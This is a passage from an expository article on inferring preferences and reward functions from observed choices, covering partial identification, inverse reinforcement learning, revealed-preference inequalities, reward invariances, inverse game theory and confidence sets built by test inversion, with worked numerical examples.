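# Inferring preferences and rewards from choices: confidence sets versus point estimates

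## Inferring objectives from choices, and why several objectives can fit

An observer can often see what an agent chooses but not what it wants. Inferring the objective from the choices is called an inverse problem because decision theory ordinarily derives behaviour from an objective. Economists face this problem when they infer a household's tastes from its purchases. Computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning when the behaviour is a sequence of actions in a changing environment, and inverse game theory when several players respond to one another.

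*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) mentions inferring objectives from choices to study animal behaviour, and for engineering tasks that somebody can demonstrate but for which nobody can write down a good objective. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) suggests auditing the pricing algorithms of rival firms by inferring their objectives.

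A few numbers, such as the weights a buyer puts on a product's features, often describe the objective. These numbers are the parameter θ. An analyst can report either a single best estimate of θ or every value that fits the data. The difference matters most when many values fit equally well, which is usually the case in this field.

### The link from objective to choice

Choices are evidence about θ only in combination with an assumption about how the agent gets from objective to behaviour. That assumption is the behavioural model. In the simplest one the agent always picks an option with the highest value. This is convenient and often false, since people make mistakes and decide with limited information. The usual alternative is logit choice, in which the agent picks better options more often. For two options A and B it sets

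ln(probability of A / probability of B) = (value of A − value of B) / temperature.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of choosing A. The temperature is the amount of randomness in the choices: at a very high temperature the agent is close to tossing a coin, and near zero the agent almost always takes the better option. (Machine-learning papers often call this model Boltzmann rationality and write it with the inverse of the temperature, so that a higher number in their formulas means less noise.)

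The preferences an analyst infers from a choice depend on the analyst's model of how the person chooses. Skalse and Abate describe a traveller who can reach the same place by a direct train or by a route with several changes that is slightly faster if no connection fails. A traveller who sometimes makes mistakes may well prefer the direct train when a perfect optimiser would take the faster route. An analyst who assumes perfect optimisation would have to conclude that this traveller dislikes changing trains.

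Given a model, each candidate θ assigns some probability to the observed choices. That probability, as a function of θ, is the likelihood. The maximum likelihood estimate is the value of θ under which the observed choices are most probable.

### A buyer who weighs two features

Suppose a buyer repeatedly chooses between products A and B, and A has one more unit of each of two features than B. The buyer puts weight θ₁ on a unit of feature 1 and weight θ₂ on a unit of feature 2, and a weight may be negative if the buyer dislikes the feature. The analyst assumes logit choice with temperature 1 and that both weights lie between −2 and 2. The buyer picks A in 70 of 100 choices.

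Suppose for the moment that 70% is the exact probability of choosing A. The difference in value between the products is θ₁ + θ₂, so the logit formula gives

θ₁ + θ₂ = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.847.

The data give only this one equation for two unknowns. A buyer with weights of about 0.42 on each feature would choose A 70% of the time. So would a buyer who puts 0.847 on feature 1 and is indifferent to feature 2, or one who puts 2 on feature 1 and dislikes feature 2, with a weight of −1.153. On a graph with one weight on each axis, the pairs that fit form a line segment from (−1.153, 2) to (2, −1.153).

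That segment is the identified set, which contains all parameter values that would produce the observed behaviour if that behaviour were known exactly. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) calls these values observationally equivalent because they all generate the same distribution of data. Econometricians call the parameters point identified if the set contains a single value, and partially identified if it contains more than one but still excludes some values. The buyer's weights are partially identified, because the data rule out almost every point in the square of possible weights but leave open whether the buyer likes feature 2 at all.

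This set depends on the assumptions as much as on the 70%. Without the limits of −2 and 2, the segment would be an infinite line. If the analyst replaced logit choice with the always-optimal model, a 70–30 split could arise only if the buyer were exactly indifferent between the products, and the equation would become θ₁ + θ₂ = 0.

Fixing the temperature also matters because choice probabilities depend only on the weights divided by the temperature. A buyer with doubled weights and a doubled temperature therefore behaves identically. The econometrics text *Multiple Choice* states that, in logit models in general, the data do not identify the scale of the coefficients. Setting the temperature to 1 fixes the unit in which the example measures the weights, but it does not narrow down the trade-off between the two features.

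### Choices that unfold over time

Many agents make a sequence of choices in which each action affects the options they face later. The standard model of such a problem is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A reward function gives the value the agent attaches to each action in each state. The agent cares about the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in every state.

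Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning computes a good policy from a known reward function. The same behavioural models apply, except that the agent now compares actions by their long-run value rather than their immediate reward. According to Skalse and Abate, most algorithms in the field assume either an optimal policy or one of two versions of the logit rule.

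Here the set of objectives that fit can be very large. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes all policies equally good, so it fits any behaviour under the always-optimal model. Doubling every reward also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Many less trivial rewards fit too. As Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, an analyst who sees an expert take an action learns that the action was optimal, but not how much worse the alternatives were. A driver who never takes the coast road may find it marginally slower or may be terrified of it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the identified set is called the feasible set, and its members are feasible rewards.

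### Sampling error and ambiguity

The calculation for the buyer treated 70% as exact, but it is an estimate from a sample. A buyer whose true probability of choosing A is 65% or 74% could easily pick A 70 times in 100. This sampling error shrinks with more data. The standard error of the observed share, which measures how much the share would vary from one sample to the next, is about 4.6 percentage points with 100 choices and under half a point with 10,000.

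The spread of possible weights along the segment is ambiguity, and it has a different source. It exists even when the choice probability is known perfectly, so more choices between A and B cannot reduce it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make the same point about reward functions. If two reward functions induce the same expert behaviour, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. Asking people which of two courses of events they prefer also cannot distinguish reward functions that rank all possible courses identically.

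Economists have long distinguished identification from statistical inference. The econometrician Charles Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, traces the distinction to a 1949 article by Tjalling Koopmans, which introduced the word "identification" into the literature. Koopmans proposed a thought experiment in which the analyst already knows the probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample can supply. Whatever the analyst still cannot determine is a problem of identification, and everything else is a problem of statistical inference. Collecting more of the same kind of data helps only with inference. According to Manski, addressing an identification problem requires stronger assumptions or a different kind of data.

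The standard error of a point estimate measures only sampling error. Suppose the analyst wants a single pair of weights for the buyer and assumes, for convenience, that the buyer cares equally about both features. The estimate is then 0.42 for each weight, with a standard error of about 0.11. If the analyst collects 10,000 choices and the share of A stays at 70%, the standard error drops to about 0.011. Yet a θ₁ of −1.1 or 1.9 would still fit the record just as well, given a suitable θ₂. The data determine the sum of the weights, but the equal split comes entirely from the assumption, and the standard error does not include uncertainty about that split.

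A confidence set can express both sampling error and ambiguity. It is computed from a finite sample and contains its target, which can be the whole identified set, with at least a stated probability, say 95%. The probability that it contains the target is called its coverage and refers to repeated samples. If many analysts each drew 100 choices from the same buyer and applied the same procedure, at least 95% of them would get a set that contains the target. For the buyer, such a set is a strip around the segment. The strip's width comes from sampling error and its length from ambiguity, so more choices between A and B make it thinner but hardly any shorter.

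Skalse and colleagues observe that ambiguity does no harm when all the objectives that fit lead to the same outcome in the application at hand. For example, predicting the buyer's next choice between A and B requires only the sum of the weights. But the objectives in the segment lead to different predictions once a new product offers more of one feature and less of the other.

### How the set became the object of study

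The idea of reporting a range of parameter values is nearly a century old. Tamer (2010), in *Partial Identification in Econometrics*, describes Ragnar Frisch's 1934 analysis of a regression in which both variables are measured with error. Frisch showed that the true slope must lie between two numbers that the analyst can compute, and that the observed correlations don't favour any point between them over another. He called this interval the "possibility set". In 1944 Jacob Marschak and William Andrews assumed that firms maximise profit, which confined the parameters of the firms' production functions to a region. They then narrowed the region with a cruder assumption, that the best firm was between four and five times as efficient as the worst.

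Economists working on revealed preference obtained bounds by a different method. Paul Samuelson in 1938, and later Sydney Afriat and Hal Varian, derived inequalities that a person's choices must satisfy if the person is optimising. As Molinari notes, this analysis includes no randomness, so it closely resembles the always-optimal model.

Applied economists mostly ignored the early work on bounds, and Tamer finds it unclear why the neglect lasted until the 1990s. This changed with a programme that Manski began in 1989. His *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (1992) already defines the study of identification as the study of what a researcher could conclude from an unlimited sample. In the approach that grew out of this work, the analyst first works out what can be concluded from the data with almost no assumptions, then adds assumptions one at a time and reports how far each one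 shrinks the set. The process may end in point identification, but that is not its purpose. Analysts are sparing with assumptions because of what Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility, which is that stronger assumptions make conclusions less believable.

The same difficulty arose early in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers at first handled it differently. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) report that Stuart Russell observed in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. Two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Russell characterised the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal. They called the size of this set "degeneracy" and tried to remove it by picking the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy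 from other policies. Later algorithms also picked a single reward, but by different rules. Some, for example, chose the reward that gave the observed behaviour the widest margin over other policies, while others used a maximum-entropy principle, which favours the account of the behaviour that assumes the least.

In 2021, Metelli and colleagues described every inverse reinforcement learning algorithm as a function that selects one member of the feasible set, which means that any statement about the accuracy of the selected reward depends on the selection rule. To avoid that dependence, they studied how much the set itself changes when the analyst estimates the expert's policy and the workings of the environment from samples. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) say that this approach circumvents the ambiguity by postponing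 the selection of a reward. Anyone who wants to act on the result may still have to choose one.

The two literatures have since drawn closer. Skalse and colleagues explicitly place their analysis of rewards in the tradition of Manski and Tamer. Liao and colleagues hold that a well-designed algorithm should identify all feasible rewards. They build confidence sets for these rewards in two-player games where payoffs are weighted sums of features, as in the buyer's case. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) extends the construction to players whose temperature is also unknown, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) applies the feasible-set approach to demonstrators who do not act optimally.

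Within the field, *Reward Compatibility* (2025) argues that the feasible set is useful only as a theoretical tool, because it contains infinitely many rewards and no algorithm can output them all. It proposes grading rewards by how badly they fit, whereas the feasible set treats every reward outside it as equally wrong. The objection is strong in large environments, where rewards can take almost any form and even describing the set requires knowing the expert's behaviour in every state. It is much weaker when a few weights describe the objective. The buyer's segment, for example, also has infinitely many members, but one equation with two limits describes it completely.

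## Which objectives fit perfectly known behaviour

If the analyst knows the agent's behaviour exactly, as in Koopmans's thought experiment, the identified set depends only on the behavioural model and any limits on the parameters. When an agent always picks the best option, each choice implies that the chosen option was at least as good as the others, so the conditions on θ are inequalities. When an agent follows a logit model, its choice frequencies also reveal how much better one option is than another, so the conditions are equations and the set is usually much smaller.

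### Budget choices

Economists first wrote down such inequalities for a shopper with a budget. On occasion t the shopper faces prices pₜ and buys a bundle of goods xₜ. A bundle x costs pₜ·x at those prices. A utility function assigns a number to every bundle, and it fits the purchases if the shopper never passed up an affordable bundle with a higher number. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that a constant utility function fits any purchases. The analyst has to rule it out by assumption, for instance that the shopper prefers more of everything.

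Afriat's theorem, from 1967, states that purchases fit a utility function of this kind exactly when there are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that, for every pair of occasions s and t,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ).

Here uₜ is the utility of the bundle the shopper bought on occasion t, and λₜ is the utility of an extra unit of money on that occasion. The inequality follows if utility is concave, which roughly means that each further unit of a good adds no more than the one before. The utility function then lies on or below its tangent at the chosen bundle, and at a best affordable bundle the slope of that tangent is proportional to the prices. So a bundle that costs 3 more than the chosen one can be better by at most 3λₜ, and a bundle that costs 3 less must be worse by at least 3λₜ. Conversely, any numbers that satisfy all the inequalities give a utility function that fits the choices.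 Its value at each bundle x is the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·x − pₜ·xₜ) over all the occasions.

Suppose a shopper buys 4 apples and 1 loaf when apples cost 1 and loaves cost 2, and later buys 1 apple and 4 loaves when the two prices have swapped. Each bundle cost 6 when bought and would have cost 9 at the other day's prices. The inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ + 3λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 3λ₂, which can both hold whichever bundle the shopper prefers. If the purchases are reversed, the shopper pays 9 each time although the other bundle costs only 6, and the inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ − 3λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 3λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible for positive λ. The identified set is therefore empty, and no utility function that rewards having more can explain these purchases.

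Economists call the general test the generalised axiom of revealed preference. It rules out any cycle of purchases in which each bundle was affordable when the shopper bought the one before it, and at least one was strictly cheaper than the one bought instead. Afriat's inequalities are linear in the unknown numbers, so linear programming can check them.

The theorem also implies that purchases of this kind can never refute diminishing returns, because if they fit any preference that always leaves room for improvement, they also fit a concave and increasing utility function. Any increasing transformation of a utility function that fits will also fit, because only the ranking of bundles matters.

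### Optimal policies in a Markov decision process

In a sequential problem with H stages, V_h(s) is the expected total reward from stage h onwards for an agent that is in state s and follows a given policy. Q_h(s,a) is the same total if the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy. The difference Q_h(s,a) − V_h(s) is the advantage of a, and a policy is optimal when no action has a positive advantage in any state at any stage. Metelli and colleagues (2023) define the feasible set as all reward functions with values between −1 and 1 for which the expert's policy meets this condition.

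Checking the condition for one candidate reward is easy, but it doesn't show what the whole set looks like. A rearrangement does. By definition, Q_h(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state:

Q_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + Σ p_h(s′|s,a) V_{h+1}(s′),

where p_h(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving to s′, and the sum runs over all next states. Subtracting V_h(s) from both sides and solving for the reward gives

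r_h(s,a) = advantage of a + V_h(s) − Σ p_h(s′|s,a) V_{h+1}(s′).

An action that an optimal expert takes has an advantage of exactly zero. An action that the expert never takes can have any advantage that isn't positive, which we can write as −A_h(s,a) with A_h(s,a) ≥ 0. A reward is therefore feasible exactly when it has the form

r_h(s,a) = −A_h(s,a)·1{expert never takes a} + V_h(s) − Σ p_h(s′|s,a) V_{h+1}(s′)

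for some non-negative A, and some V that is zero after the last stage. This is Lemma 3.1 of Metelli and colleagues. (An earlier statement, in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), has a plus sign before the sum, but the derivation requires a minus.)

The factor 1{expert never takes a} equals 1 for actions the expert avoids in that state and stage, and 0 for the rest. A_h(s,a) is the unknown loss the expert would suffer by taking an avoided action. V_h(s) is the value of being in state s at stage h, and the analyst may choose it freely for each state and stage. The sum is the expected value of the next state. The formula subtracts this value because if an action leads to a very good state and the expert is still no better off for taking it, the immediate reward must be correspondingly low. When rewards lie between −1 and 1, neither A_h nor the absolute value of V_h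 can exceed H − h + 1, the number of stages left.

The formula contains no choice frequencies. An expert who takes an action 1% of the time yields the same feasible set as one who takes it 99% of the time, because an optimal agent randomizes only among actions that are equally good.

The set always includes the zero reward, for which A and V are zero everywhere. Skalse and colleagues exclude it in most cases with a stronger behavioural model, in which the expert takes every optimal action with positive probability. An action that the expert never takes must then be strictly worse than the ones it does take, so A is positive wherever the expert avoids an action. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the expert sometimes takes each of the actions tied for best. A driver who is indifferent between two roads but always takes the left one out of habit would violate it, and the analyst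 would wrongly infer that the driver dislikes the right one.

Researchers have also widened the set to cover more practical cases. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers an analyst who does not know how far ahead the expert looks, so the set contains pairs of a reward and a horizon. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* allows some slack in the inequalities because the demonstrators are imperfect.

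### A two-state example

Suppose there are two states, and in each the agent can stay or switch to the other. The reward depends only on the state, so a reward function is a pair of numbers (R₁, R₂), each between −1 and 1. The problem continues forever, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent switches in state 1 and stays in state 2, so it always ends up in state 2.

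Under this policy the value of state 2 is V(2) = R₂ + γR₂ + γ²R₂ + … = R₂/(1 − γ), and the value of state 1 is V(1) = R₁ + γV(2). Staying and switching bring the same immediate reward, so the agent need only compare where they lead. In state 1 the observed action leads to state 2 and the alternative leads back to state 1. In state 2 the same is true: staying leads to state 2 and switching leads to state 1. Both optimality conditions therefore come down to V(2) ≥ V(1). Substituting the two values gives

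V(2) − V(1) = (1 − γ)V(2) − R₁ = R₂ − R₁,

so the policy is optimal exactly when R₂ ≥ R₁. A matrix inequality for state-only rewards, due to Ng and Russell and restated in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), gives the same answer.

The feasible set of reward pairs (R₁, R₂) is the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1), which is half of the square of possible rewards. It includes (−1, 1), for an agent that loves state 2 and hates state 1, and (−1, −0.99), for an agent that finds both states awful but state 2 very slightly less so. It also includes the whole diagonal R₁ = R₂, including the zero reward. The set does not depend on the discount factor, so an analyst who does not know how patient the agent is would report the same triangle.

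The triangle has an area, whereas the buyer's identified set was only a line segment. Inequalities cut pieces off the parameter space but usually leave its dimension unchanged. Opposing pairs of inequalities are an exception. If the agent occasionally switched in state 2, both actions would have to be optimal there, which requires R₁ = R₂ and would shrink the triangle to its diagonal. Under the always-optimal model, a single accidental switch would therefore imply that the agent is indifferent between the two states, which is a good reason to consider models that allow for mistakes.

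### Choices with noise

For a logit chooser, each pair of options gives an equation for the difference in their values, as products A and B did for the buyer. Choice probabilities over K options therefore determine K − 1 independent differences in value, but not the level of the values, because adding the same number to every value leaves the differences unchanged. If the values are weighted sums of features, each difference gives a linear equation in the weights, and the weights are point identified when there are as many independent equations as weights.

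Statisticians call the special case of pairwise comparisons the Bradley–Terry model. If item i has value vᵢ, then i beats j with probability exp(vᵢ)/(exp(vᵢ) + exp(vⱼ)), again with the temperature set to 1. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. The gaps in value are ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.847 and ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405, so A's value is about 1.25 above C's and A should beat C 78% of the time. If A instead beats C half the time, no values fit, and the identified set is empty. If nobody compares items in one group with items in another, the values within each group are identified up to a constant, but the gap between the groups could be any size.

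Noise in a judge's choices makes it possible to measure how much better one option is than another. A judge who never makes mistakes would choose A over B every time, whether A was slightly better or vastly better. Skalse and colleagues prove a version of this for comparisons between stretches of behaviour in a Markov decision process. Comparisons with logit noise determine the reward more tightly than error-free ones, because the error rate depends on the size of the difference. They warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. If a judge's errors depended more on tiredness than on how close the options were, the error rate would be a poor measure of the difference between them.

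### Noisy behaviour over time

Cao and colleagues derive the identified set for a noisy agent in a sequential problem. Their agent maximises its expected discounted reward plus λ times the entropy of its policy, where entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the available actions. Researchers call such behaviour entropy-regularised, and λ acts as the temperature. The best policy for this agent turns out to be a logit rule over long-run values, with

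λ ln π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s),

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and both Q and V now include the future entropy bonuses. Rearranging as before gives

r(s,a) = λ ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′).

This formula closely resembles the one for an optimal expert, except that λ ln π(a|s), which the analyst knows, replaces the unknown loss −A. The analyst can therefore infer from behaviour how unattractive each rare action is.

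The observed policy does not determine the value function V. Cao and colleagues prove that for every function V, exactly one reward function produces that policy and has V as its value function. With n states and k actions, a reward function has nk numbers. The policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so n numbers remain undetermined, one for each state.

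Every V works, which is surprising because V must be the value function of the very reward that the formula builds from it. Cao and colleagues prove this by taking the difference between that reward's actual value function and the chosen V. The smallest difference over all states must be at least γ times itself, so it is zero or positive. The largest must be at most γ times itself, so it is zero or negative. The two functions are therefore equal in every state.

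One member of the set has V = 0 in every state, and its reward is λ ln π(a|s). An agent with this reward has no reason to look ahead, since all states are worth the same to it. Any policy that gives every action some probability therefore fits an agent who cares only about immediate reward. Cao and colleagues note that many maximum-entropy methods implicitly assume such a short-sighted agent. They consider separating immediate rewards from future ones the fundamental challenge of inverse reinforcement learning, and knowing the policy in one environment does not separate them.

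Economists had this result almost twenty years earlier. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved it in 2002 for dynamic discrete choice, the economists' name for logit-type choices over time. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that the policy depends only on differences between actions, so adding the same amount to the long-run value of every action in a state doesn't change it. The same reasoning applies to a single choice. Researchers in both fields usually add a normalisation, which picks one member of the set to represent all of them. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the characterisation to very general spaces of states and actions, where rewards for events of probability zero are also unconstrained.

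In the two-state example, the rewards that fit a noisy agent form a line segment instead of a triangle. Suppose the agent is entropy-regularised with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. It can reach the same two states from either state, so V(1) and V(2) differ only by the immediate reward, and V(2) − V(1) = R₂ − R₁ as before. The log-odds of going to state 2 rather than state 1 are then 0.9(R₂ − R₁) in both states. If the agent goes to state 2 70% of the time, R₂ − R₁ = 0.847/0.9 ≈ 0.94. Within the square, this is a segment from (−1, −0.06) to (0.06, 1), which excludes the zero reward. The discount factor did not matter for the optimal agent, but it does here. With γ = 0.5, the difference would be about 1.69.

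In a related model, Boltzmann rationality in the strict sense, the agent chooses by the logit rule but rates each action as if it would act optimally from then on. This model replaces λ ln π(a|s) with λ ln(π(a|s)/π(a*|s)), where a* is the agent's most frequent action in that state, and V is again free. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, note that the feasible sets for the optimal, entropy-regularised and Boltzmann models are all unbounded, even when the policy is known exactly, so any bounds, such as the limits of −1 and 1, come from the analyst.

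### Changes to a reward that leave behaviour the same

Another way to describe an identified set is to start from one reward that fits and list the changes that keep it fitting. Skalse and colleagues call these changes invariances. The best known is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′, where Φ is any function that gives a number to each state. The agent gains γΦ(s′) on arriving in s′ and loses Φ(s′), discounted by γ, on leaving it one step later, so the additions along any path cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which the agent cannot influence. The rewards that Cao and colleagues find are exactly those obtained by adding every possible shaping to λ ln π(a|s), with Φ = −V.

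When rewards may depend on the next state as well as on the action, more reward functions fit the same behaviour. The analyst can raise the reward for one possible outcome of an action and lower it for another, as long as the expected reward stays the same. Skalse and colleagues call this redistribution. A gambler who cares only about expected winnings is indifferent between a certain 5 and a fair coin toss that pays 10 or nothing, so we cannot tell from the gambler's choices how a reward is spread over outcomes.

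Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which actions are optimal, but it does change how a logit chooser behaves at a given temperature, because larger differences in value produce fewer mistakes. The table below lists Skalse and colleagues' main results. The noisy cases assume logit noise with a known temperature. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions.

| What the analyst knows exactly | Changes to the reward that remain possible |
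|---|---|
| An optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal, including potential shaping, redistribution and positive scaling |
| A Boltzmann or entropy-regularised policy | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of all possible pieces of trajectories | None, except to rewards for impossible moves |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ in every starting state, and any change to rewards for moves that the agent can never reach |
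| Error-free comparisons of lotteries over whole trajectories | The changes in the row above, and positive scaling |

Comparisons of pieces identify the reward so well because they include very short pieces. A judge who compares a single move with doing nothing directly reveals the reward for that move, which rules out shaping. Real judges rarely see such comparisons, so the result is an upper limit on what could be learned from this kind of data.

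Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the goal is an optimal policy for the same environment. Every reward that fits the noisy comparisons or noisy policy has the same optimal policies as the true one. Skalse and colleagues find an exception when the data are error-free comparisons of trajectories, with no comparisons of lotteries over them. These comparisons give only a ranking, and in an environment with chance events an agent must also know whether a good outcome is worth the risk of a bad one.

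The cancellation can fail in a different environment. Suppose the analyst recovers a reward that contains shaping for γ = 0.9 and gives it to an agent with γ = 0.5. The agent then collects an extra 0.4Φ(s′) each time it enters s′. Since Φ can be arbitrarily large, this extra reward can outweigh the true reward. Skalse and Abate prove that no behavioural model with this invariance can guarantee a usable reward for another discount factor, however close, and they obtain a similar result for changes in the transition probabilities. The guarantee fails for the worst reward in the set, and many others may transfer well, but the analyst can't tell which ones from behaviour in the original environment.

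### Two players in a zero-sum game

In a game, how good an action is depends on what the other player does. Liao and colleagues study zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Player 1 has m actions and chooses action a with probability μ(a). Player 2 has n actions and chooses action b with probability ν(b). Player 1 then receives Q(a,b).

The behavioural model is quantal response equilibrium. Each player follows the logit rule and values an action by its expected payoff against the other player's actual mix of actions. With temperature τ,

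μ(a) is proportional to exp(Σ_b Q(a,b)ν(b)/τ),

ν(b) is proportional to exp(−Σ_a Q(a,b)μ(a)/τ).

Predicting behaviour from payoffs means solving both lines at once, because each player's strategy appears in the other's. The inverse problem is easier. The analyst already knows μ and ν, and the logarithm of each line is linear in the payoffs. Comparing every action with action 1 removes the unknown factors of proportionality and gives

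Σ_b [Q(a,b) − Q(1,b)] ν(b) = τ ln(μ(a)/μ(1)) for a = 2, …, m,

Σ_a [Q(a,b) − Q(a,1)] μ(a) = −τ ln(ν(b)/ν(1)) for b = 2, …, n.

There are m + n − 2 equations. Liao and colleagues assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of d known features, so that Q(a,b) = φ(a,b)·θ. The equations then take the form

Xθ = τy,

where the matrix X combines the features with the players' strategies, and y lists the logarithms on the right-hand side with their signs. The weights are point identified if and only if X has rank d, which means that d of the equations are independent. At a minimum, d cannot exceed m + n − 2.

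Having enough equations is necessary but not sufficient to determine the unknowns. In matching pennies, both players show a coin, and player 1 wins an amount k if the coins match and loses k if they don't. There are two equations and only one unknown, k. But in equilibrium both players show heads half the time, whatever the stakes. Against an opponent who mixes evenly, heads and tails earn the same on average, so k has a coefficient of zero in both equations. The rank is therefore 0, and every value of k fits equally well, including zero. The rank depends on how the players behave as well as on which features the analyst chose, and it can be too low in games where the equilibrium is most balanced.

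When the rank is too low, adding any vector v with Xv = 0 to a solution gives another solution. The solutions form an unbounded flat set with d − rank(X) dimensions, which is a line if one equation is missing and a plane if two are. To bound the set, Liao and colleagues require the squared length of θ to be at most some number M, just as the limits of −2 and 2 did for the buyer. With finite samples, they also allow a small error in the equations. An analyst who needs a single answer can choose the shortest θ that solves the equations, but the players' behaviour gives no reason to prefer it.

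The same system of equations applies in every state of a game that unfolds over time, with Q(a,b) as the long-run payoff. Liao and colleagues let all states at a given stage share the same weights, so each additional state adds equations but no unknowns, which makes the rank condition easier to meet. Once the analyst has the long-run payoffs, subtracting the expected value of the next state gives the immediate rewards.

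### When the temperature is unknown

Liao et al. and Cao et al. assume the temperature is known, but an analyst observing real players seldom knows it. When it is unknown, the scale of the weights is undetermined, as it was for the buyer, because if θ and τ solve Xθ = τy, so do kθ and kτ for any positive k. A sequential problem with an unknown temperature has both this multiplicative ambiguity and the additive one from potential shaping.

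*Blind Inverse Game Theory* resolves the ambiguity by assuming that θ has a known length, which can be set to 1. The analyst solves Xβ = y for the ratio β = θ/τ, using least squares if the strategies are estimates. Since θ has length 1, β has length 1/τ, which determines τ and then θ. If β is (3, 4), for example, its length is 5, so the temperature τ is 0.2 and the weights θ are (0.6, 0.8).

According to the paper's main identification theorem, this determines θ and τ uniquely if and only if X has rank d and the players do not choose all their actions equally often. The second condition is redundant. If X has rank d and θ has length 1, then Xθ is nonzero, so y is nonzero and play is not uniform. Matching pennies fails the rank condition. When the rank is too low, fixing the length of θ does not resolve the missing directions, and the paper uses a set of solutions instead.

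If an analyst assumes the wrong length for θ, the estimated temperature is wrong by the same factor. For example, assuming a length of 1 when the true length is 5 makes the temperature five times too low. The weights shrink in the same proportion, so their ratios remain correct. In simulated games with 20 actions per player and 8 features, the error in the direction of θ stayed low for assumed lengths between a tenth of the true length and ten times the true length.

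The paper presents this as robustness, which is right for the relative importance of features but not for the estimated temperature, whose scale comes entirely from the assumed length of θ. The normalisation sets an arbitrary unit, which does no harm within a single game but matters when an analyst compares two pairs of players. The conclusion that one pair is twice as noisy as the other holds only if θ has the same length for both. Their behaviour would look exactly the same if the apparently noisier pair were just as careful but cared half as much about the outcome.

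## Confidence sets from testing each candidate objective

One way to build a confidence set, called test inversion, is to test each candidate θ and keep those under which the observed choices would not be surprising. For each candidate, the analyst computes a misfit, a number measuring how far the candidate is from satisfying the conditions that the data impose. The test also needs a critical value, the largest misfit the analyst will tolerate. For a 95% set, the critical value must be high enough that the misfit of the true θ exceeds it in at most 5% of samples.

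The confidence set contains the true θ in at least 95% of samples, because the true θ is excluded only if its own test rejects it, which happens in at most 5% of samples. An analyst can test a million candidates without correcting for the number of tests, because errors about the other candidates don't affect whether the set contains the true one.

For the buyer who picked A in 70 of 100 choices, a candidate pair of weights predicts log-odds of θ₁ + θ₂, and the observed log-odds are 0.847. Their standard error is about 1/√(100 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.218. In large samples the observed log-odds approximately follow a normal distribution, which puts 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard errors of the mean. The test therefore keeps a pair of weights if its sum is within 1.96 × 0.218 ≈ 0.43 of 0.847, or

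0.42 ≤ θ₁ + θ₂ ≤ 1.27.

Weights of (1, 0) and (2, −1) both pass. Weights of (0, 0), which would make the buyer choose each option with equal probability, fail by a wide margin.

This strip is 0.86 wide. Its coverage is only approximately 95%, and the approximation is poor when the sample is small or the buyer nearly always picks the same product. If all the choices were A, the observed log-odds would be infinite and the formula would give no strip.

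### Covering the whole set or only the true value

All pairs of weights with the same sum predict the same behaviour, so the buyer's strip contains either the whole identified set or none of it. In other problems a confidence set can contain only part of the identified set, so the analyst has to decide what the 95% refers to.

Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people whether they prefer A to B, and 400 say yes, 400 say no and 200 don't answer. Without any assumption about those 200, the share who prefer A could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Each endpoint is an estimate with a standard error of about 1.55 percentage points. To cover the whole interval with 95% probability, the analyst can extend each end by 1.96 standard errors, which gives 37.0% to 63.0%. Each extended end then fails to reach the true endpoint in 2.5% of samples.

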